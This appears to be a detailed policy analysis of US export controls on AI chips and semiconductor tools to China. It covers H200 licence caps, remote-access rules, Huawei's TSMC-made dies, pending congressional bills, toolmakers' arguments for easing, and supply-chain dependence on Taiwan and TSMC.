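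An exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of a product to China will not exceed 50% of its shipments to US customers and that the sales will not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China and other countries of concern.

The policy also lets the US government collect a 25% tariff on H200s sold to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China, so they pass through US customs. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) estimates that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies a price of about $30,000 per chip for 900,000 chips. At the $27,000 that ServerNews gives, the same number of chips would raise about $6.1 billion.

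#### How many chips the cap allows

IAPS counts the 50% from each product's launch and puts the initial ceiling at 900,000 H200-equivalents. It expects the ceiling to rise by 150,000 a quarter at first, then level off as American customers move to newer chips. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* (2026) gives 890,000, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, gives just under one million. These estimates are close, but they may share a source, which weakens their agreement as evidence. IAPS based its 900,000 on an analysis from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security.

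Analysts disagree more about how much difference the chips would make. IAPS equates 900,000 H200s with about two years of Chinese production, based on an estimate that China can make 227,400 to 606,400 Hopper-equivalents a year (Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200). In a later brief, IAPS says the full quota would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level, which implies that level is equivalent to at most about 356,000 H200s. By Epoch AI's higher estimate, the quota equals about one year of Huawei's output alone, and selling all of it would reduce Nvidia's advantage from about 26 times Huawei's compute to 13 times the combined Chinese total.

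IAPS also doubts that BIS can enforce the conditions. The H200 has no remote off switch, and a buyer that has received several hundred thousand chips in one purchase may not care much about losing the next licence.

#### What Nvidia sold

Far fewer chips than this appear to have reached mainland users, mainly because Beijing held them back. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Wang and Delach write that Beijing authorised 400,000 H200s for those three companies early in 2026, but the companies did not order them at the time. By July, total approvals looked likely to stay below 200,000. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November, says several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each,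 while 600,000 sat in Hong Kong.

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter ending in October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Even if these were all H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia would have sold only about 89,000 chips, so most of the Hong Kong stockpile must have come from outside that quarter's sales.

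US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those 600,000 chips are already in China under the rules, and Nvidia's halt does not change that. If Beijing approved the imports, the mainland could quickly gain about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei makes in a year. A forecast that assumes no chip sales from November 2026 should allow for this possibility.

Chinese companies can also still buy weaker chips that comply with the US limits. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

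### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, for example by renting time on one in a Malaysian data centre. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes BIS guidance, issued on 31 May 2026, that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries still need licences for advanced chips. But the law was unclear on renting chips that someone else owned.

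Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence from anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre knowing that the data centre gives companies based in China, or owned by Chinese parents, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals 758 H200s, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The seller has to find out whom the data centre serves. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

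The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to China. Buyers with US parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

A Chinese company could still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, which the rule does not cover. It could also rent 757 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres, using about 7,600 in total without crossing the limit at any of them. If it linked the sites to train one model, the rule would probably count them together, so splitting up rentals suits many small jobs better than a large training run.

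The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also backed a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power.

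### Huawei's dies from TSMC

A Chinese designer can also get around tool controls by having a foreign foundry (a contract chipmaker) such as TSMC make its chips. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend accelerator and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had produced matching dies for Sophgo, another Chinese designer, and stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery.

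CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million dies made by TSMC, enough for a million Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. Those chips would equal roughly 600,000–800,000 H100s, depending on whether one uses DeepSeek's tests or the chip's specifications. That is close to a year of Huawei's current output, and China needed no new chipmaking tools to get the dies.

The case exposed a weakness in rules that depended on what a foundry knew about its customer. A foundry can see the design of a die but not which company will put it in an accelerator. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips. They can overcome the presumption only in set ways,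 such as by showing that the bureau has approved the designer. If TSMC received an order like Sophgo's today, it could not rely only on the customer's word that the die was for something harmless.

The November 2026 rule tightened this check. It removed two ways for designers to overcome the presumption if they or their parent companies are based in China, certain other countries of concern or the five newly controlled countries. It also requires a licence for a foundry to ship a restricted chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those without BIS approval face immediate disruption.

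Anyone proposing to ease the tool controls also needs to consider this check. If it failed, Chinese designers could again get dies from the world's best fabs, and tool controls would do little to stop them.

### The AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills

The three export bills that congressional leaders cleared for the annual defence package in early December would tighten controls on both chips and tools. The MATCH Act covers the tools. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. It also has provisions against remote access through overseas data centres, including some provisions that the White House added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

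An earlier House version would have required Commerce to notify congressional committees 30 days before approving licences for certain sales, and Congress could have blocked a sale by passing a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Congress has not yet published the package, so it is unclear whether it keeps the congressional review.

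The Chip Security Act aims to stop buyers abroad from passing advanced AI chips on to countries such as China. Commerce would have to write a rule under which exported chips come with some way of tracking their location or monitoring inventories. Nvidia and others in the industry had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its location-tracking software.

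Tang and Tran report that early prototypes could locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is precise enough to show that a server sold to Brazil is now in Asia, but not whether it is in Hong Kong or Shenzhen. Nvidia's tracking also seemed to work only on Blackwell-class chips, so it would not help locate H200s already in China.

### Whether chip sales keep China dependent

Some people who support tool controls still want to sell China chips. They argue that American imports take customers away from Huawei and keep Chinese developers on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Officials seem to have concluded that the sales could slow China's push for chip independence, Tom's Hardware's *The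 Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports. The argument needs all of these premises:

1. Chinese companies will buy American chips if Washington allows it.
2. Those purchases replace purchases of Chinese chips.
3. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers improve more slowly because they lose the revenue, experience and software developers that those customers would have brought.
4. Tool controls stop China from making enough good chips to do without the imports.
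5. The slower progress of Chinese suppliers is worth more to the United States than the compute China gains from the imports.

Chinese companies want the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times its price a year earlier. But Beijing decides how many chips companies may import. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, but in 2025 Beijing told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, which left H20s idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Beijing has since capped H200 purchases and has reportedly required some buyers to purchase a minimum amount of Chinese chips.

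Beijing's reasons partly support the American argument. Wang and Delach found Chinese state media warning that Nvidia chips would crowd out domestic ones and that CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, would lock developers in. Chinese officials therefore seem to agree that large imports would hurt Huawei, which is a good reason to expect them to keep imports small.

It's less clear that an imported chip replaces a Chinese one. Khan and colleagues expect Huawei's output to fall well short of Chinese demand. Huawei could then lose some customers to American suppliers and still sell every chip it makes, so American chips would add to China's total compute. The price rises at Huawei and other designers in 2026 fit this view, though higher memory costs explain part of them.

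TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026 and the foreign share to fall from 34% to 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). This shows that Huawei and its Chinese rivals are not short of customers under the present limits. It does not show what larger imports would do to them. Suppose Chinese suppliers sell 79 servers and foreign ones sell 21. If buyers then took 60 more foreign servers on top, the Chinese share would fall to 49%, but Chinese suppliers would still have sold all 79. (The 80% should not be set beside IDC's figure of 41% for 2025 as if the share had doubled. TrendForce's own figure for 2025 works out at 66%, so the two firms must be counting differently.)

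The premise that chip sales keep China dependent on imports also conflicts with the premise that they take sales from Huawei. While tool controls keep Chinese-made chips scarce, China needs imports, but those imports take few sales from Huawei. They could take more if China made plenty of good chips, but then China would no longer depend on them. Easing the tool controls would help China make more good chips, so selling it both chips and tools would give up the dependence that is supposed to justify the chip sales.

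The software part of the argument is more plausible, because developers can get used to CUDA even while Huawei sells everything it makes. Beijing has also limited this effect, by steering companies towards Chinese processors for inference (running finished models) while allowing H200s for training. Chinese developers might therefore keep using CUDA for training but stop using it for inference. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales help China train frontier models in the short term and don't appear to have changed its drive for its own chips.

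Little evidence supports the claim that selling chips to China deprives Huawei of business at the volumes Beijing allows. Selling chips while withholding tools may still make sense for other reasons, since the sales bring in revenue and Washington can stop them.

### The Dutch complaint about American chip sales

The Dutch complain that Washington licenses American companies to sell AI chips to China while pressing the Netherlands to give up sales of chipmaking tools there. Their complaint assumes that the chips help Chinese AI at least as much as the tools do, and that a fair policy would treat the two alike.

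For immersion scanners, the first assumption holds over the next year or two, because Chinese fabs already have spare scanner capacity, while the full H200 quota would roughly double a year's supply of compute. The American counterargument, that chips age while scanners keep working, is true, but Bernstein's forecast suggests that a ban on immersion scanners would have most of its effect after 2028. The counterargument is much stronger for EUV scanners, which could raise both the yield and the density of Chinese chips.

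A rule that stopped both companies' sales to China would hurt ASML far more than Nvidia. Licensed Hopper sales to China were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in its last reported quarter, while ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

The complaint weakened in November, when Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments and Washington restricted remote access. But the January licensing policy is still in force. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would block Blackwell-class chips but leave the H200 open to case-by-case licences, while the MATCH Act would stop sales of the immersion scanners that ASML can still ship. If the final text keeps that difference, the Dutch could reasonably argue that the United States is easier on its own exports. That alone would not justify easing the tool controls, because Washington could also remove the inconsistency by ending H200 licences.

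## Testing the toolmakers' case for easing

Toolmakers oppose tighter limits on their sales to China, and most of their reasons would also support easing the limits that exist. The Hindustan Times made their case in December 2026. It argued that Chinese sales help fund the research that keeps these companies ahead, and that a ban would speed up China's work on substitutes. The case has four steps:

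1. Toolmakers spend money from China on research that they would otherwise cut.
2. Controls hand Chinese sales to foreign or Chinese rivals.
3. Controls make China's own tool industry grow faster.
4. Easing the controls would undo enough of this damage to keep American and allied toolmakers ahead.

The last step needs its own evidence, because controls can do damage that easing can't undo.

### Toolmakers' sales in China

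China bought about 15% of the equipment ASML sold in 2022 and 40% in 2024. By then every major toolmaker was earning roughly 40% of its revenue there, according to McGuire. He puts Tokyo Electron's 2024 sales in China at more than $5.5 billion, and the combined sales of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA there at more than $20 billion. China's share of sales has fallen since.

| Toolmaker | 2024 | 2025 | Latest quarter of 2026 |
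|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Over $11.5 billion (40% of equipment sales) | About €9.5 billion (29.1% of revenue) | About €1.9 billion (23% of equipment sales) |
| Applied Materials | $10.1 billion (37% of revenue) | $8.5 billion (30%) | $2.64 billion (25%) |
| Lam Research | About 40% of revenue | 43% of revenue in the September quarter | $2.89 billion (35%) |

Applied's annual figures, from Applied Materials (2025), are for fiscal years ending in October. The two euro figures for ASML are estimates based on its total sales and China's share of them.

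ASML's sales to China are falling much less than China's share of its revenue. ASML expects China to supply about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). On total sales of €44–45 billion, that would be about €8.9 billion, 6% less than in 2025. China's share would drop by almost a third because ASML's sales to the rest of the world would grow by about half.

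The American companies' latest quarters show the same pattern. The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026) reports that Applied's sales in China rose about 35% in a year while their share of its revenue fell from 29% to 25%. Lam's sales in China grew by about a quarter, and EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) shows their share of its revenue falling from 43% to 35%. But Lam expects its Chinese revenue to drop in the December quarter.

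Controls explain part of the decline in 2025. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told investors that several rule changes had shrunk the Chinese market open to the company, according to MarketBeat (2025). Lam also says US licence rules have reduced its Chinese revenue.

Stockpiling explains another part of the fall in China sales. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen argues that Chinese fabs bought tools early because they expected stricter rules. The head of ASML said in July 2024 that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to absorb the tools they had. ASML (2025) then forecast a significant fall in its 2026 China sales, six months before the MATCH Act was introduced in Congress. Easing controls can't restore sales that fell because fabs had already bought the tools.

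### Whether research budgets fell

Applied increased its research spending by 10% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, from $3.2 billion to $3.6 billion, even though its Chinese sales fell by $1.6 billion, or 16%. The company's accounts, in edgar.tools' *APPLIED MATERIALS INC /DE*, show that research spending rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Applied Materials (2026) reported another increase for the quarter that ended in January, from $859 million to $928 million.

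The company announced job cuts in late 2025, which cost it $181 million. But it also spent $4.9 billion that year buying back its own shares, more than it spent on research.

ASML's research spending has held up too. The company forecast about €1.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, and its *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) gives €1.3 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

A rough worst case shows how much lost revenue these companies could absorb. If Applied had lost all $8.5 billion of its Chinese sales in fiscal 2025, its gross profit would have fallen by about $4.2 billion, at its average gross margin of 48.7%. Its operating profit, after research and other running costs, was $8.3 billion, so it could have paid for all of its research and still made about $4.1 billion.

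ASML could absorb the loss of its Chinese sales even more easily. Its gross margin for 2026 should be around 56%, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). At that margin, its Chinese sales should bring in about €5 billion of gross profit this year. Its operating profit in the third quarter alone was €5.2 billion. Losing the Chinese market entirely would hurt shareholders badly, but would not force either company to cut research.

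A better version of the argument is that companies base their research spending partly on expected sales, so a smaller market can lead them to spend less even if they have plenty of cash. Srabanti Chowdhury, a Stanford engineering professor interviewed by Feingold in *US policy pivot on chip sales in China*, says that American companies lose scale as well as revenue when they lose a large, growing group of customers.

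Applied's recent history gives this some support. Its revenue grew less than 3% a year between fiscal 2022 and 2024, while its research spending grew 8% a year. China's share of its sales peaked at 45% in early fiscal 2024, according to Asianet Newsable. Chinese orders probably made it easier to keep raising the research budget when other customers were buying less.

The likely gain from easing is still small. Applied lost $1.6 billion of Chinese sales in fiscal 2025. If easing had restored those sales and Applied had spent its usual 12.6% of revenue on research, its research budget would have been about $200 million (6%) larger. Applied's total revenue grew by $6.1 billion in fiscal 2026 with the controls in place.

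### Who took the lost sales

A toolmaker that loses a Chinese order may make the sale elsewhere. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July 2024 that the company models world demand for wafers and doesn't mind which country makes them. Allen concludes that controls mostly moved demand for advanced tools to places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

That reasoning works for ASML because nearly every fab needs its scanners, but it works less well for Applied and Lam. If a Chinese fab replaces a Lam etching machine with a Chinese one, the world makes as many wafers as before, but Lam loses the sale for good.

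Allied rivals have also taken some American business. The House Select Committee found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined revenue from Chinese companies closed to American sellers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. That increase overstates what American toolmakers lost, because none of them makes the scanners that ASML sold to those companies. Tokyo Electron's part of the increase is better evidence, since it competes with Applied and Lam in etching, deposition and cleaning, but the combined figure doesn't show how large that part is.

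Letting American companies sell to these fabs again could win back some of the orders that now go to Tokyo Electron. That would help the American companies, but it would not put American and allied firms as a group any further ahead of China. Washington could also equalize the terms of competition by getting Japan to tighten its rules, as McGuire recommends.

Some Chinese chipmakers avoid American tools even when they could buy them. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, cites toolmakers who said this practice had significantly slowed the growth of their sales in China. In 2019, when no significant US control applied to the memory maker YMTC, it and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time on removing American technology.

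American toolmakers have also moved production abroad. In 2016 the three big companies' sales in China were worth 1.1 times all US exports of such tools to China. Allen calculates that this ratio rose to 1.5 by 2020 and 3.1 by 2024, so most of the tools they sold there no longer came from American factories. Industry sources told him that the companies at first moved production to avoid rules that covered only shipments from US soil.

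Easing would probably not bring those factories back. Allen's sources say Chinese customers now require their suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep US citizens out of the supply chain. Taxes matter too. In its fiscal 2025 accounts, Applied mentioned new tax incentives in Singapore, where it is expanding.

### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

Bernstein puts local toolmakers' share of tool sales in China at under 10% in 2021, 15% in 2023 and over 25% in 2026. Allen, however, calculated 9.6% for 2023, and Shivakumar and colleagues say the share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The 35% is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's figure for 2026, so the two estimates probably count different things. Bernstein's series is the safer guide to the trend because all its estimates come from one firm.

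Even an accurate figure for Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market can overstate their progress. Suppose they account for $15 of every $100 in sales. If their sales rise to $20 while foreign sales fall from $85 to $60 because fabs are using up their stockpiles, the Chinese share rises from 15% to 25%, although Chinese toolmakers' sales have grown by only a third.

Chinese toolmakers' gains are also mostly in older technology. Shivakumar and colleagues put their share of the Chinese market at 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, and report that Naura supplies 60% of certain furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production. They also say the overall share has passed the 30% target in Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan. But the 30% target that Allen quotes from the plan's technical roadmap was for equipment at 14–20 nm, so sales to mature fabs don't show that China has met it.

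China is much further behind in lithography. Chinese fabs have begun trials of domestic immersion scanners, but planned output is still small, and the roadmap had called for domestic production before 2025. According to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, doesn't regard Chinese companies as a competitive threat and says they lack drive and haven't made significant progress.

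Fouquet has a reason to reassure his investors, and ASML has a reason to warn Congress that a ban would create rivals. Both messages can be true if Chinese toolmakers lack drive because their customers can still buy from ASML. A ban on immersion scanners would then remove one of the obstacles to progress in Chinese lithography.

China also reportedly has a prototype EUV machine. According to Shivakumar and colleagues, former ASML engineers built it in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines obtained on the secondary market. To supply a fab, China would still have to make its own mirrors and light sources and keep the machine running reliably for months. Fouquet said in late 2024 that China was 10–15 years from matching ASML's most advanced machines. The prototype is a reason to treat his estimate as the slowest likely case, but it doesn't show that China is close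 to printing chips with EUV in volume.

### Whether controls caused the growth

The two CSIS papers disagree about this. Shivakumar and colleagues think the main obstacle for Chinese toolmakers used to be a lack of willing customers. Beijing spent an estimated $150 billion on the chip industry and pressed companies to buy Chinese, but the companies preferred foreign products, which were better. Export controls gave them a reason to switch, because a fab that relied on American tools could suddenly lose access to them. Toolmakers also need a working fab to test and improve their machines, so the lack of customers had held back quality as well as sales.

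Allen replies that China's policy of self-sufficiency came before the US controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the 2015 roadmap set targets for immersion and EUV scanners years before the United States restricted either. Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, before the main US controls. China also came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them without any pressure from export controls.

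The solar example shows that China can build up an industry without being cut off from foreign suppliers, but it doesn't rule out that a cutoff would make a difference. Chipmaking tools are also far more complex than solar equipment.

Allen's best evidence is research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. It grew very quickly from 2015, but growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If controls had set off the boom, growth should have sped up. He gives two possible reasons for the slowdown: the 2022 controls cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and experts, and Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines. Growth also tends to slow as companies get bigger. The data leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which may be where much of the response to the controls took place.

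The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one is mainly describing supply and the other demand. Allen says there is strong evidence that controls made the Chinese government and Chinese companies want better local tools. He denies only that wanting them was enough. Most likely, China would have built up its toolmakers anyway, and since 2018 the controls have brought them more customers while making their machines harder to build. The net effect is unclear and probably varies by tool. The added customers matter most in etching and cleaning, where Chinese machines were already usable, while the missing technology matters more in lithography and inspection.

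### What easing could still reverse

Even if the controls caused much of the substitution, easing them may not stop it. YMTC began replacing American tools because it feared future controls, and that fear would remain after the rules were eased. Chowdhury expects China to treat any relaxation as temporary and to keep investing in its own suppliers. Allen says no US policy could persuade Beijing to give up the effort.

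Beijing's purchasing rules also limit the gain. Beijing reportedly demands that at least half of the tools for new capacity come from Chinese suppliers, and Shivakumar and colleagues say it has told companies to buy domestic equipment even when it is less advanced. If Beijing enforces the demand, foreign toolmakers would compete for at most $50 of every $100 spent, compared with a little under $75 today.

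American companies would probably bear most of that loss. Lithography accounts for about a quarter of world spending on tools, and Chinese fabs have to buy nearly all their lithography tools abroad. To reach half of the total, Chinese suppliers would need about two-thirds of the spending on everything else (etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection). Applied, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron would share the remaining third. Easing US restrictions would affect how those four companies split the orders more than it would affect the total.

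Easing would bring in the most new sales where China has no good substitute, such as in advanced inspection and etching tools. Chinese fabs would probably buy these quickly regardless of Beijing's policy. But these machines are also the most likely to raise yields of AI processors and memory, so the easing that would earn toolmakers the most money would also pose the greatest security risk. If easing covered only simple tools, they would compete with Chinese products that are already good enough.

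Access could also help Chinese companies copy foreign machines. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market, IO+ reports. Chinese fabs already have hundreds of immersion scanners to study, so they would learn little from buying more of the same models. The risk is greater with newer models and with parts for Chinese toolmakers.

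### Whether easing would make other fabs wait longer

The toolmakers' case assumes that they have machines to spare for China. In late 2026 they are short of several kinds.

| Tool | Supply | Signs of shortage |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | About 65 in 2026, about 85 planned for 2027 | ASML expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028 |
| Immersion DUV scanners | About 130 in 2026, about 170 planned for 2027 | ASML expects the same |
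| Lam's etching and deposition tools | Limited by parts suppliers | Some December shipments will slip to March |
| Applied's tools | Sales at record levels | Customers order earlier and want delivery sooner |

The scanner numbers come from ASML (2026). The company is also looking into a further 30% increase for 2028. Customers are already placing orders for delivery that year, and some have asked about 2029 and 2030. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States accounted for 76% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, so any delay would mostly affect them.

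EUV scanners are scarce, but China can't buy them, so it isn't competing with other buyers for them. If the Dutch government let ASML sell ten to China in 2027, those ten would take up about six weeks of ASML's planned output.

Chinese fabs and other chipmakers now compete mainly for immersion scanners. ASML would make about 390 in 2027 and 2028 if it carried out both planned production increases, and Bernstein expects China to need 220, more than half. The MATCH Act would free most of those machines for other buyers, and lifting its ban later would let Chinese fabs compete for them again. Easing the current Dutch limits on newer models might not greatly increase the number China buys, but it would add Chinese demand for the models that Taiwanese, Korean and American fabs use.

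The shortage of American tools looks milder. Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits* cites an analyst's estimate that Lam's delayed shipments are worth perhaps $300–400 million. That is less than 5% of a quarter's revenue. Lam would not confirm the figure, and its chief executive, Tim Archer, expects to catch up very soon. If easing brought Lam another $400 million of Chinese orders in such a quarter, the backlog of late shipments would roughly double unless Lam served other customers first.

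Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales* reports that Applied's customers now give it rolling forecasts for the next eight quarters. This gives Applied time to plan for more Chinese demand. The supply of parts could limit tool output more than assembly does. Archer said demand on some of Lam's suppliers is growing faster than Lam's own business. Chinese toolmakers buy similar pumps, generators and gas systems, so easing the controls on parts could lengthen the wait for tools even if no finished tools went to China.

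The shortage also weakens the argument that sales to China support toolmakers' research. While ASML can sell every scanner it makes, it loses little revenue when it can't sell one to China, because another customer buys it. In a slump, a lost Chinese order would leave a machine unsold, so sales to China would do more to protect research budgets, and other fabs would have little reason to worry about longer waits. Toolmakers expect the boom to last at least through 2027, so easing restrictions that year would probably do little for research and would make some fabs outside China wait longer.

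## Measuring dependence on Taiwan and TSMC

American companies design most of the world's AI accelerators, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Letting China buy more chipmaking tools would not give American designers anywhere else to make their chips. But it could change how much China would lose if a conflict stopped Taiwan's output, and how China's chip supply would compare with that of the US afterwards.

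### One accelerator's route to a server

Nvidia designs its GB300 processor in California. TSMC makes its two dies on a 4 nm process, mainly in Taiwan and now also in Arizona. South Korean companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC joins the dies and memory with its CoWoS packaging, and server makers mount the finished module on a board and build the board into a rack.

Dies made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reports that TSMC flew the first GB300 processors it made in Arizona to Taiwan to be packaged. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, finds that the supply chain now starts and ends in the United States, but that packaging is still done offshore.

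| Step | Main location | Possible outside Taiwan in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm processor dies | Taiwan | Yes, in TSMC's first Arizona fab |
| 3 nm processor dies | Taiwan | Not at TSMC until the third quarter of 2027 |
| HBM | South Korea | Yes |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Only in small volumes, at other companies |
| Server assembly | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | Yes |

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have nearly 60% and about 20% of the HBM market, according to the Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Memory depends on Taiwan more than these shares suggest, because Micron, the American supplier, makes part of its DRAM there, and SK Hynix has TSMC make the bottom die of its HBM4 stacks. Nvidia's new Rubin chips use HBM4.

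### How large Taiwan's share is

Published figures run from 46% to over 90% because they measure different things.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| All foundry capacity, 2023 | Taiwan 46% |
| Foundry capacity at 16/14 nm or better, 2024 | Taiwan 66% |
| Capacity for processes that use EUV, 2023 | Taiwan 80% |
| Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | TSMC 72.5% |
| Leading-edge chips, 2026 | TSMC about 90% |
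| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90% |

The two 2023 figures are TrendForce's, reported in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*. The 2024 figure is from TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024), and the revenue share is from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). IFP puts TSMC's share of leading-edge chip capacity at almost 90%, while an October Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*, puts its share of production at over 90%. The packaging figure, from Domino Theory's *Taiwanese packaging ecosystem adjusts to AI boom*, is the least certain because "advanced packaging" has no fixed definition.

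The figures near 90% are the right ones to use for AI accelerators, because the 66% figure includes 14 nm lines, which nobody would choose for a modern accelerator. *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience* (Yeh, 2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes TSMC as a single point of dependency that makes nearly all advanced AI chips.

Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity appears to be falling more slowly than TrendForce expected. In 2024, TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's share of capacity at 16/14 nm or better would drop to 55% by 2027. A newer TrendForce forecast, which SemiMedia reports, gives about the same share for 2030. If both forecasts define advanced chips in the same way, the shift away from Taiwan is running about three years late. The newer forecast also has the US share rising from 10% in 2024 to about 28% by 2030.

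### What TSMC has built in Arizona

| Plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Producing since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building finished; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Tools due in September 2027; output in 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm and A16 | Site preparation began by July 2026 |
| Packaging | CoWoS and related methods | Meaningful output may not come before late 2028 |

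Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) gives the second fab's date. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the schedule for the third fab's tools and the status of the fourth fab, while 聯合新聞網 gives 2028 for the third fab's first output. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists the processes. The packaging estimate is from TVBS News.

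Monthly output is harder to establish. On its website, TSMC promises only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month for the Arizona site. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* gives about 10,000 a month for the first fab, with a plan to reach 30,000, but Silicon Wire is an obscure source, so its figure is usable only as an assumption. Customers have reportedly booked all four fabs, three of which aren't producing yet, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026).

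Under an earlier plan, TSMC's Arizona site would grow to roughly 100,000 wafers a month and make about 30% of the company's output at 2 nm and beyond, according to TechSpot's *TSMC pushes 2 nm manufacturing ahead of schedule, fast-tracks Arizona buildout*. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC's monthly target for 3 nm alone is 165,000 wafers. The whole Arizona site would therefore have about 60% of the capacity TSMC is targeting for that one node.

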